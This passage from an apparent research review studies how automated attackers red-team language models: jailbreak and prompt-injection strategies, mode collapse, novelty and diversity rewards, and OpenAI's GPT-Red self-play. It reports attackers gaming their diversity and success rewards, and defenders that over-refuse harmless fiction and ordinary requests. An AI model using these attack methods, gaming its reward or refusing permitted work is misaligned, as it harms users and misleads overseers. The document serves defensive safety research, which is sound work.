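GFN and S-GFN both succeeded against the original model more than 90% of the time, but S-GFN found 134 distinct attacks and GFN about 18. The model still failed against 22.5% of S-GFN's attacks after training on GFN's, but against only 0.03% of GFN's after training on S-GFN's. Because the two attackers started with similar success rates, a difference in their strength is less likely to explain this result than it is in CHASE.

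Earlier work on GFlowNets supports the same conclusion. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), models trained on a GFlowNet's attacks resisted other attackers trained with reinforcement learning. *Active Attacks* (2025) found the same asymmetry as Kwon and colleagues. Models trained on its attacks blocked those of other methods, but in most cases more than 30% of its attacks got past models trained on the other methods' attacks.

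However, in the rest of the table, more distinct attacks don't consistently produce a better defender. GFN found the fewest distinct attacks of the four, yet the defender trained on them was the second best at resisting S-GFN. The defenders trained on Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming did much worse, although those methods had found 75 and 33 distinct attacks.

One likely reason is that GFN and S-GFN learned to attack the same target from the same starting model, so their attacks may resemble each other. The researchers used the released version of Jailbreak-R1 without retraining it for this target, and only 7.4% of its prompts succeeded. Rainbow Teaming works through a fixed grid of styles and topics, so it could cover the whole grid and still miss attacks that S-GFN found.

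The comparison also counts only harmful responses. A defender that refused almost everything would score close to zero, just as the S-GFN-trained one did.

### Earlier experiments with human writers

Machines generated all the attacks in these experiments. The closest controlled comparisons with human writers are from 2021 and are about reading comprehension, where people wrote difficult examples instead of jailbreaks.

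In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages.

Some of these crowdworkers tried to fool a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, while the others wrote ordinary questions. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

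The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each passage where three of the five questions had fooled the model, they put those three in one set. They put three random questions from the same group of writers in a second set, whether or not those questions had fooled the model, and three ordinary questions in a third.

Training on the questions that had fooled a model helped with other adversarial questions. On three earlier adversarial tests, a model called RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more often after this training than after training on ordinary questions. But on 9 of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. It got 35.1% of biomedical questions exactly right, for example, compared with 30.3% after training on the random adversarial set and 23.5% after training on the questions that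 had fooled it.

The bonus seems to have made the questions less varied. In test samples of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers noticed BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. A red-teamer who gets a bonus for each success has a similar reason to drop any strategy that usually fails.

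The other experiment gave the writers more time. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), people wrote sentences that either followed from a given paragraph or didn't. The experiment used only ten paragraphs but ran for 20 rounds, and each of three groups wrote 550 sentences per round. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

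For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model on a test that experts had written separately. By round 20, data from the group facing the updated model produced the most accurate one, which made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. That group's data was also slightly more varied, with 25,600 different word pairs compared with 23,300 in an ordinary set of the same size. But its sentences were also longer and more complex, so variety was not the only difference between the two sets.

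The results of the two studies are mostly compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether adversarial data helps. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data, and in the longer experiment ordinary data was also ahead at first. The longer experiment ended with about 700 examples for each of its ten paragraphs, while the BERT training sets had only about three questions for each of thousands of passages. In terms of the toy model, the longer experiment had enough examples per paragraph for a model to learn each paragraph's difficulties.

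The two studies also measured different things. The 26% improvement was on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues tested their 2021 models on two datasets from outside those paragraphs, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy. So neither study found that adversarial data generally improved performance on unfamiliar material.

It is still unclear why unfamiliar material produced losses in one study and no change in the other. The models' starting points may explain the difference, since those in the longer experiment had already trained on three large ordinary datasets. In the question-answering study, the losses became less common when the researchers combined adversarial questions with 23,100 ordinary ones.

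### Harder, fresher or simply more attacks

Varied attacks often differ from repetitive ones in other ways that could explain any gain in robustness. They may be harder to resist, closer to the current model's weaknesses, or more numerous once near-copies are removed. Good results in practice don't show which difference was responsible. For example, OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks come from a model that trained against a succession of attackers, so the number, difficulty and variety of attacks probably all changed together.

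Some evidence suggests that harder attacks help even without more variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders together. When they replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a benchmark from the WildTeaming project, fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, compared with 85.9% before any training. Their attackers tended to settle on a few framings, so greater variety probably doesn't explain the improvement.

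That narrowness may also have limited how robust the model became. Against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that real users had shared, the success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, and the larger attacker helped very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that more diverse training attacks would have helped, but they didn't test this.

The reading-comprehension studies give mixed evidence on whether difficult examples make better training data. In the 20-round experiment, people who tried to fool the unchanging model wrote sentences that were slightly more alike than ordinary ones, measured by each sentence's overlap with its nearest match. Training on their data still produced a better model. In the question-answering study, questions that had fooled a model were usually worse training data than random questions from the same writers. Difficulty seems to help when the test is similar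 to the training data, but it can hurt elsewhere if writers make their examples difficult by concentrating on a few weaknesses.

Fresh attacks also seem to help. When the same number of sentences was collected, retraining the model after every round gave better results than leaving it unchanged. In CHASE, the mean reduction in the harm score rose from 43.2% after one cycle to 66.1% after two and 76.0% after three, as the attacker adapted to each new defender. But every cycle also added training, which could explain some of the improvement. However, attacks in the competitions that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, so an attack can be useful for training a model it was not designed for.

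*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that robustness doesn't require a large number of training examples. Its defence leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples raised the share of attacks that OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43.2% to 91.6%. With 60 of each, the share reached 97.4%. The test used 2,115 prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training data.

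The harmful examples were split equally between plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and computer-optimised jailbreaks, so the smaller training set had only five of each. Even this small amount of variety helped a lot. This may be because the model could already refuse, and the defence only had to make refusal more likely. In the toy model, this would mean that resistance to a few strategies carries over to many others. It is less clear that a few dozen examples would be enough for prompt injections, where refusing is usually the wrong response.

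*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied guard models, which monitor another model for bad behaviour. More diverse safety data consistently helped guard models recognise some unfamiliar failures, such as scheming, but made no difference or did harm with others. This is only indirect evidence about whether varied attacks make a trained model more robust, because recognising a failure is a different task from resisting an attack.

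Training attacks probably need to be diverse when a developer expects attacks unlike those it already has and resistance to known attacks carries over poorly to new ones. GFN and S-GFN provide the best support for this. But no fixed amount of variety is always necessary, and a varied set of weak or outdated attacks can be worse than a narrower set that suits the model.

### The cost in over-refusal

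A defender can also become robust by refusing too much. When Obidov and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, the model rejected 97.1% of attacks but answered only 10.4% of ordinary harmless instructions. Their own method rejected 99.4% of attacks and answered 97.8% of the harmless instructions. The two defenders would look almost equally good if judged only by attack success rates.

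The CHASE-trained defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 XSTest prompts, which are safe but look dangerous. It answered 76% of the requests for definitions and just 8% of the prompts set in harmless contexts such as games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern as sensible because many jailbreaks use fiction, but it probably makes the model less useful to people who write fiction.

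The paper doesn't report how often the PAIR-trained defender answered harmless fictional prompts. If it answered more of them than CHASE's defender did, part of CHASE's advantage came from refusing fiction in general. The choice of harmless training examples may be partly responsible for such refusals, since ordinary instructions don't teach a model to distinguish a murder mystery from a jailbreak disguised as one. Xue and colleagues found that closely matched harmless examples reduced over-refusal much more than general instructions did.

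Training against stronger attacks can also make a model answer fewer harmless prompts. In the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, while the one trained against the smaller attacker answered 95.6%.

Avoiding over-refusal could increase the number of training examples needed to cover varied attacks. If every strategy in the toy model also needs 50 harmless prompts that resemble its attacks, covering 20 strategies takes 2,000 examples instead of 1,000. People or programs then have to supply varied harmless prompts as well as varied attacks.

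### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could test these explanations by building training sets that differ in one respect at a time. It would start with a large pool of successful attacks, label their strategies, and run each attack many times to see how often it succeeds. It could then combine:

- 2 or 20 strategies
- attacks that succeed in a few runs or in most of them
- attacks collected all at once or refreshed as the defender improves
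- 250, 1,000 or 4,000 attacks

This gives 24 kinds of training set. With five versions of each, using different strategies and random seeds, the experiment would take 120 training runs, which should be affordable with small open models. Varying the strategies between versions is important because a narrow set might do well simply by containing a strategy that many other attacks resemble. The goals and scenarios should be equally varied in every set, so that only the variety of strategies changes.

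Every defender would need the same number of matched harmless examples. The developer should also compare defenders at similar rates of over-refusal, for instance by adjusting the share of harmless examples until the rates agree. Otherwise the defender that refuses most often will look the most robust.

The most informative tests would use strategies absent from every training set and let people and automated attackers adapt to each defender. If variety matters, models trained on sets with 20 strategies should be more robust at both levels of difficulty, whether or not the attacks are fresh. If difficulty explains the earlier results, their advantage should disappear when the attacks are equally hard to resist. In the toy model without carry-over, no training set would help against a new strategy, so any improvement on these tests would be a direct measure of carry-over.

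## How automated attackers work and why they also become repetitive

Automated attackers can easily make many attempts. With AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis made 305,400 attempts against an open model in about 23 hours on five graphics processors. The 464 people in the arena made fewer than that in three weeks.

An automated attacker that is rewarded for each success often ends up repeating a few attacks that work, a tendency called mode collapse. Workers on Mechanical Turk had much the same incentive because Anthropic paid them by the task, so they reused a template for insults.

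### Turning a language model into an attacker

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot, and an attack succeeded if a classifier labelled the chatbot's reply offensive. They tried four ways of producing attacks, each requiring more training or feedback than the last:

1. Prompting: they asked a language model to continue a list of questions. It wrote 500,000, and about 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.
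2. Examples: they added questions that had worked to the prompt, so that the model would write similar ones.
3. Supervised fine-tuning: they trained the model on the questions that had worked.
4. Reinforcement learning: the model wrote a question, and its reward was the classifier's score for the chatbot's reply.

Reinforcement learning worked best. In one version, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But the method was prone to mode collapse from the start. In that same version, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked.

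Recent attackers use the same loop but usually start from a specific goal. In the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker receives a harmful request and writes a prompt to disguise it. The target answers, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 10 for relevance (a), harm (c) and detail (d). The attacker's main reward is

a(c + d) / 200.

The attacker gets no reward for an irrelevant answer, however harmful it is. A second score measures whether the attack still pursues the original request, since the attacker could otherwise switch to an easier one.

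This training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% of held-out requests. The same model with its refusals removed, but no training in attacking, succeeded on only 22.5%, so the gain evidently came from skill and not just willingness to attack.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker meant to pursue any goal stated in plain English. For each goal, a large model wrote a list of specific examples, a list of ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the result. Combining the lists gave about 36,000 prompts for the attacker, a much smaller model. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 if its output was too badly formatted for a program to find the attack.

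After training, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds, such as getting a model to write malware.

### Why a reward for success causes mode collapse

Suppose an attacker has two strategies against the bakery's assistant. A fake notice from head office succeeds 60% of the time and a hard-luck story 50%. If the attacker uses strategy k with probability πₖ and it succeeds with probability qₖ, then

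expected success = Σₖ πₖqₖ.

An attacker that uses the fake notice and the hard-luck story equally often succeeds 55% of the time, while one that uses only the fake notice succeeds 60% of the time. The attacker therefore improves its score by dropping the hard-luck story, even though the story works half the time and exposes a different weakness.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty and π₀ is the original model's probability of writing attack y, the best the attacker can do is to write y with probability

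π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(q(y)/β).

If the original model was equally likely to write either attack, the trained attacker uses the fake notice 2.7 times as often as the hard-luck story when the penalty weight is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when it is 0.01. A heavy penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to the original model, which wasn't very good at attacking.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares attacks within a group. If rᵢ is the reward for the i-th attack in the group, the training signal is

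Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes attacks with above-average rewards more likely. Once the hard-luck story makes up only 1% of attacks, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing one, so the attacker rarely learns from it. If all 16 attacks are fake notices and all of them succeed, the signal is zero and training doesn't change the attacker.

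Training the defender at the same time should help, because once the assistant learns to reject fake notices, the hard-luck story becomes the better choice for the attacker. But an attacker that has almost stopped writing hard-luck stories may try many new versions of the notice before it returns to those stories.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay for novelty as well as success. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues did this in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the CRT attacker that Zhao and colleagues later tested. In simplified form, the reward for attack x is

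s(x) − λ₁o(x) − λ₂m(x),

where s(x) measures success, o(x) is the overlap in wording with earlier attacks, and m(x) is the similarity in meaning. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much repetition costs. The full reward also includes a bonus for unpredictable wording and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Suppose λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 0.5. A strong attack with a success score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.35. A weaker but more original attack, with a success score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2, gets 0.50. The reward for a trick also falls as the attacker repeats it, so the attacker eventually has to switch to a different one.

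The weights are difficult to set. If λ₂ rises to 1, the strong but repetitive attack earns −0.1, while an entirely original attack that fails earns 0. The attacker could then do better by writing original attacks that fail than by repeating one that works. Multiplying success by novelty would avoid this problem, since a failed attack would always earn 0.

Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid them. This result is mainly of historical interest now because the model dates from 2023. The idea of a novelty bonus has lasted longer, and so have its problems with measuring novelty.

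### Filling a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) prevents strategies from competing with each other. The researchers drew up a grid of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack, which gave 100 cells. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick an attack from the grid and choose a cell to aim for.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the attack to fit the new cell's risk and style.
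3. Discard the new attack if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Run it on the target, and have a judge compare the response with the response to the cell's current attack.
5. Keep whichever attack produced the more harmful response.

For the bakery, the rows could be a discount, free delivery and another customer's address, and the columns could be a fake notice, a hard-luck story and role-play. A role-play attack that works 10% of the time keeps its cell until a better role-play attack for the same goal replaces it, even if a fake notice works 60% of the time.

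The method succeeded more than 90% of the time against models available at the time, but the variety of its attacks depends on the grid's categories. If nobody included encoded text as a style, for example, the grid has no cell for it. A full grid also contains only 100 attacks, so a developer that needs thousands has to repeat the search, keep the attacks that were replaced, or add categories.

### Generating goals first

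An attacker that is rewarded for any harmful response can earn that reward by eliciting only the easiest harm. Padmakumar and colleagues give the example of an attacker that learns to elicit only profanity, although its judge detects many other problems.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) addresses this repetition by separating the choice of goal from the choice of strategy. A language model first generates many goals, each with its own grading rules, so an attacker assigned to get free delivery, for example, earns no reward for getting a discount.

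The attacker next writes several attacks on the same goal, one after another, with its earlier attempts in view. Its reward depends on success and on how much each attack differs from those attempts. The researchers measured this difference after removing the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that the reward would depend on style instead of topic. They tested the method on indirect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks.

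The attacks were considerably more diverse than those of earlier general methods. The design resembles STAR, in which Weidinger and colleagues assigned human red-teamers their targets, but a program can keep track of far more past attempts than a person can. But varied goals don't guarantee varied strategies, because an attacker could still use a fake notice for every goal unless the style reward detects the repetition.

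### How much variety survives training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker only to succeed and measured how the variety of its attacks changed. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker twice wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and trained on the results, for a total of 24 updates. The defender trained on some of the successful attacks at the end of each round. Tava ran the experiment three times.

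For each of 26 other requests, the attacker wrote eight attacks. The measure of variety is

retention = Σ_b d_b(trained) / Σ_b d_b(untrained),

where d_b is the mean cosine distance between the attacks on request b. A retention of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. The last column gives the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender.

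| Run | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 | Success, before training → round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their initial spread while becoming much more successful. The loss may be larger than it sounds, because mean distance is not very sensitive to the number of strategies. In an idealised set of ten equally common strategies with nothing in common, the mean distance is 0.90. A retention of 0.63 would reduce it to 0.57, which is equivalent to having only two or three such strategies.

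The decline was uneven, with retention rising to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second in run 2. A developer who checked only at those points would have concluded that the training made attacks more varied. But retention also counts failed attacks, and the early variety in run 2 was mostly among those, since the attacker still succeeded on only 4% of first attempts at round 4.

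Tava stopped at round 12, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that retention had fallen clearly below 0.75 in all three runs. Stopping at that point could exaggerate the decline, because retention fluctuated. In run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Pure chance is unlikely to explain the decline, since all three runs gave similar results, but the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

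Length also explains part of the decline. The attacks roughly doubled in length in two runs, and long attacks tended to be more similar to each other even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention at round 12 rose to between 0.68 and 0.72.

### More repetition, but also more of almost everything

Tava also used embeddings to label the strategy of each successful training attack. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, compare each run's first three batches of training attacks with its last three. Each column covers 13,824 attempts.

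| Strategy | Successes, first batches | Successes, last batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 80 | 3,550 |
| Asking for another format, such as a list or translation | 290 | 880 |
| Invented background or situation | 55 | 620 |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 90 | 430 |
| Role-play | 20 | 120 |
| Disguised wording | 3 | 6 |
| Claimed authority | 4 | fewer than 3 |

Fiction and hypotheticals grew from 14% to 63% of successful attacks, and the effective number of strategies, calculated from entropy, fell from about 3.8 to 3.0. Yet the trained attacker found more successful attacks for every strategy except claimed authority, although the increase for disguised wording was negligible.

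This makes mode collapse less damaging for a developer that can discard the surplus. If 50 examples of a strategy were enough, as in the earlier toy model, the first batches would cover four strategies and the last would cover five. However, the raw counts overstate the number of distinct examples, because more of the attacks were near-copies by the end. For a typical request in the evaluation set, near-copies rose from at most 5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%.

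The three runs also ended with different mixtures of strategies. After the final update, fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other strategies had substantial shares. A developer who looked only at retention scores would have missed this difference, because the two runs scored almost the same (0.64 and 0.62). Combining the output of several attackers might recover some of the lost variety, although all three runs found very little in the two rarest categories.

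Tava's experiment had no comparison with a fixed defender, so it can't show whether training the defender caused the narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also narrowed when they trained against GPT-4.1, which stayed the same throughout. Mode collapse therefore doesn't require an adapting defender, and Tava's results suggest that an adapting defender doesn't reliably prevent it either.

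### Attempts to preserve variety during training

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies based on entropy, which here measures how evenly an attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. One rewards higher entropy in the first five tokens, which often determine the attacker's strategy. The other, OPEFO, adjusts each token's influence during training to keep the total entropy stable.

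They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per request:

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attack | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without a remedy, the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. OPEFO changed little. The bonus produced a wider range of settings, including documentaries, training courses and consultancy work, but reduced the success rate by about ten percentage points. The attacks became incoherent when the maximum bonus rose from 0.1 to 0.15.

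Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the new settings superficial because every attack still hides the request in a harmless fictional or professional situation. That may be a little harsh. PIAtlas, the list of techniques behind AutoPI, puts fiction and false pretexts in separate classes, so some of the new settings would count as different techniques. Developers should therefore decide what counts as a strategy before testing whether an attacker has collapsed.

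Their broader explanation is convincing. An attacker can begin a sentence in many ways and still use the same strategy, such as describing a crime novel. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly, giving the attacker different instructions during training, or using a pool of different defenders. OpenAI took the last approach with GPT-Red.

If both models start joint training unprepared, the defender soon dominates because rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first, then alternated between the two models every ten steps. They kept the defender from the point where the attacker's success levelled off, because further training risked overfitting it to a narrow set of attacks.

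Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker thousands of different assignments, and it often followed the examples and disguises they suggested. But reinforcement learning did not by itself improve diversity. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse.

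They then added a reward for diversity. In one setting, this made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's, and attacks succeeded more often on new kinds of goals but slightly less often on familiar ones. In another setting, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. The researchers weighted the two rewards equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights, which might have prevented the collapse.

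Their reward measured how much an attack differed from a fixed collection written by the untrained model, not from the attacker's other recent attacks. In principle, the attacker could earn the reward by writing the same unusual attack every time.

Repetitive attacks can waste training and also weaken the defender. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which researchers added automated attacks built largely on two templates to a defender's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

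### Gaming the diversity reward

An attacker trained on a diversity score can learn to raise it without finding new ideas. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, which tended to settle on one pattern. When the researchers rewarded diversity, attackers changed capital letters and added irrelevant opening text, which raised the measured diversity without changing the method of attack.

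In the jam example, an attacker could put a different weather report before each copy of the hidden line. The resulting attacks would share fewer words and their embeddings would be farther apart, but a defender trained on them would still be exposed to only one strategy.

Attackers also learn to exploit flaws in how success is rewarded. In an early experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, a program treated any code in the response as evidence of malware, so the attacker learned to make vague requests for security scripts. These often produced code, but it wasn't necessarily harmful. Some attackers also copied the example in their instructions. The researchers saw much less of this after they introduced varied assignments and separate grading questions for each goal.

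Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers in longer conversations sometimes answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it. They gave no reward for attack-writing when the output contained signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists. Such rules help only against tricks the developer has already noticed.

A reward for covering named techniques should be harder to game, as Damianakis and Psounis argue, because changing a message's capitalization doesn't change its technique, for example from a fake notice to a hard-luck story. The reward would still depend on a reliable judge, and an attacker could earn extra reward by packing several techniques into every message.

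### Searching technique by technique

AutoPI does not train the attacker. After trying a standard template, it has a language model work through the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas. When an attack fails, a judge explains why, and the model tries up to three more versions of the same sub-technique. The search stops after the first success in each scenario. Unlike a trained attacker, AutoPI keeps trying unpopular techniques no matter how often they have failed elsewhere.

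Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with a version of AutoPI that only reworks the standard template, and with two attackers prepared in advance, PIMiner and CtH. CtH learned by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. The success rates come from runs that used equal or less compute, including preparation. For CtH and PIMiner, the coverage figures come from longer runs, which should have helped them.

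| Attacker | Scenarios with a successful attack | Techniques covered, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking the template | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |

More than 99% of CtH's successful attacks claimed authority, and 95% argued that the model had an obligation to comply. These attacks often combined several techniques, so they were not all identical, but they relied heavily on the same few. The trained attacker was much better than the sweep at breaking scenarios but worse at finding different ways to break them.

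The two versions of AutoPI show the same trade-off without any training. More attempts increase variety only if the attacker uses them to try something different. The version that reworks the template had produced all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt in each scenario, and later attempts added no new ones. The sweep had produced 24 by then and reached 31 by the 529th attempt.

The template was written for the benchmark, which helps explain its high success rate. On the 41 scenarios from the human arena, the unchanged template failed every time. Reworking it succeeded in 12 scenarios, compared with 14 for the full sweep. When a developer has no good starting attack, searching widely may therefore reduce the success rate little or not at all, although a difference of two scenarios is too small to be conclusive.

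Google appears to reward its automated red-teamer for fundamentally different manipulation techniques rather than new wording, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They write that Google hasn't published how it divides techniques into types or any coverage figures. Outsiders therefore can't compare its attacker with AutoPI or check how well it avoids repetition.

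Robust models also limit how much variety an attacker can demonstrate. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's full sweep made about 44,500 attempts and succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios, four of which the standard template alone could break. AutoPI's six successes covered nine techniques, while CtH's five covered seven. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on any of these attacks, so nobody yet knows whether AutoPI's wider range would make better training data than CtH's larger number of successes.

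## GPT-Red and direct comparisons of human and machine attackers

OpenAI's last premise is that automated attackers can supply attacks as numerous and diverse as training needs. In the experiments described so far, they easily produced enough attacks, but most of the attackers became repetitive as they became more successful. GPT-Red is a much larger attempt to achieve both quantity and diversity, and OpenAI has compared it directly with human attackers.

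### People against automated jailbreaks in 2024

Humans did better in an earlier comparison, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), by Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers. Human red-teamers and six automated methods tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences against jailbreaks.

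Most of the red-teamers had tested several leading models before their release. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation with the model. If the first red-teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. The automated methods count as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

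| Defence | People | Six automated methods combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a fourth defence, CYGNET, although automated attacks had failed every time in its developers' tests. A developer who chose between CYGNET and RR by automated success rates would therefore have picked CYGNET, which people broke more often.

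Successful human attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and the researchers compiled 537 successful conversations. People found failures that the machine attackers missed, but so slowly that a large training set would be expensive.

The comparison was uneven because people could use several turns, while the automated methods sent only one message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. Some of the human advantage may have come from the longer conversations, and the researchers advise caution in comparing the two sets of results.

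Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that human red-teamers and adaptive automated attacks can get past defences that had looked almost unbreakable.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red had several forerunners. By December 2025, OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning in its automated red-teaming of the Atlas browser agent. For GPT-Red, it started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker alongside a group of defenders, a method called self-play. OpenAI's paper describes a loop of seven steps. For the jam attack, they would go like this:

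1. A program selects an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders. Here, a user has asked for a summary of a scone recipe.
2. The program selects an insertion point and a goal. GPT-Red may edit one part of the recipe page and has to get the defender to recommend the jam.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. It eventually submits one version, and the program discards the results of the earlier tries.
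4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. If GPT-Red has broken the rules, for instance by changing the user's request, its reward is 0.
5. The program inserts the submitted attack into the recipe page, and the defender carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender recommends the jam. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted line and summarises the recipe.
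7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the loop starts again.

The third step lets GPT-Red work somewhat like a human red-teamer. After a query, it can often see what the defender did, the probability of each token, and the judges' assessments of the result. It can also write code that tests many variants at once. In a separate experiment with an attacker without such training, revising an attack after each query worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

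The validity check blocks easy ways to earn the reward. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate it, since the user would learn nothing new. It also rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

OpenAI got most of its environments by converting tasks it already used to train its models' abilities. When the defender opens an email, web page or file, the program interrupts and lets the attacker edit part of it. The arena's organisers wrote 41 scenarios by hand, whereas this method can turn almost any suitable task into a scenario. This removes much of the preparation that slows human exercises. It also means GPT-Red practises mainly in situations for which OpenAI already had a task.

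OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls this the largest documented safety training run. It hasn't published the number of attacks the system produced or their cost, so nobody can compare GPT-Red's cost per success with the arena's $4.60 in prize money. But GPT-Red can write, test and revise attacks without supervision, so it can clearly produce a great many.

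OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to test whether training the attacker was worthwhile. It trained some defenders against an attacker that learned alongside them and others against a fixed model, which could query the defender in some runs. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. That attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved to another. Its early attacks included simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, and more elaborate ones appeared later.

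These experiments support using trained attackers over untrained ones. They don't show that machines provide better training data than people, because no defender was trained on human attacks for comparison.

### One defender or many

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI reports that training against many defenders reduced this problem, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack.

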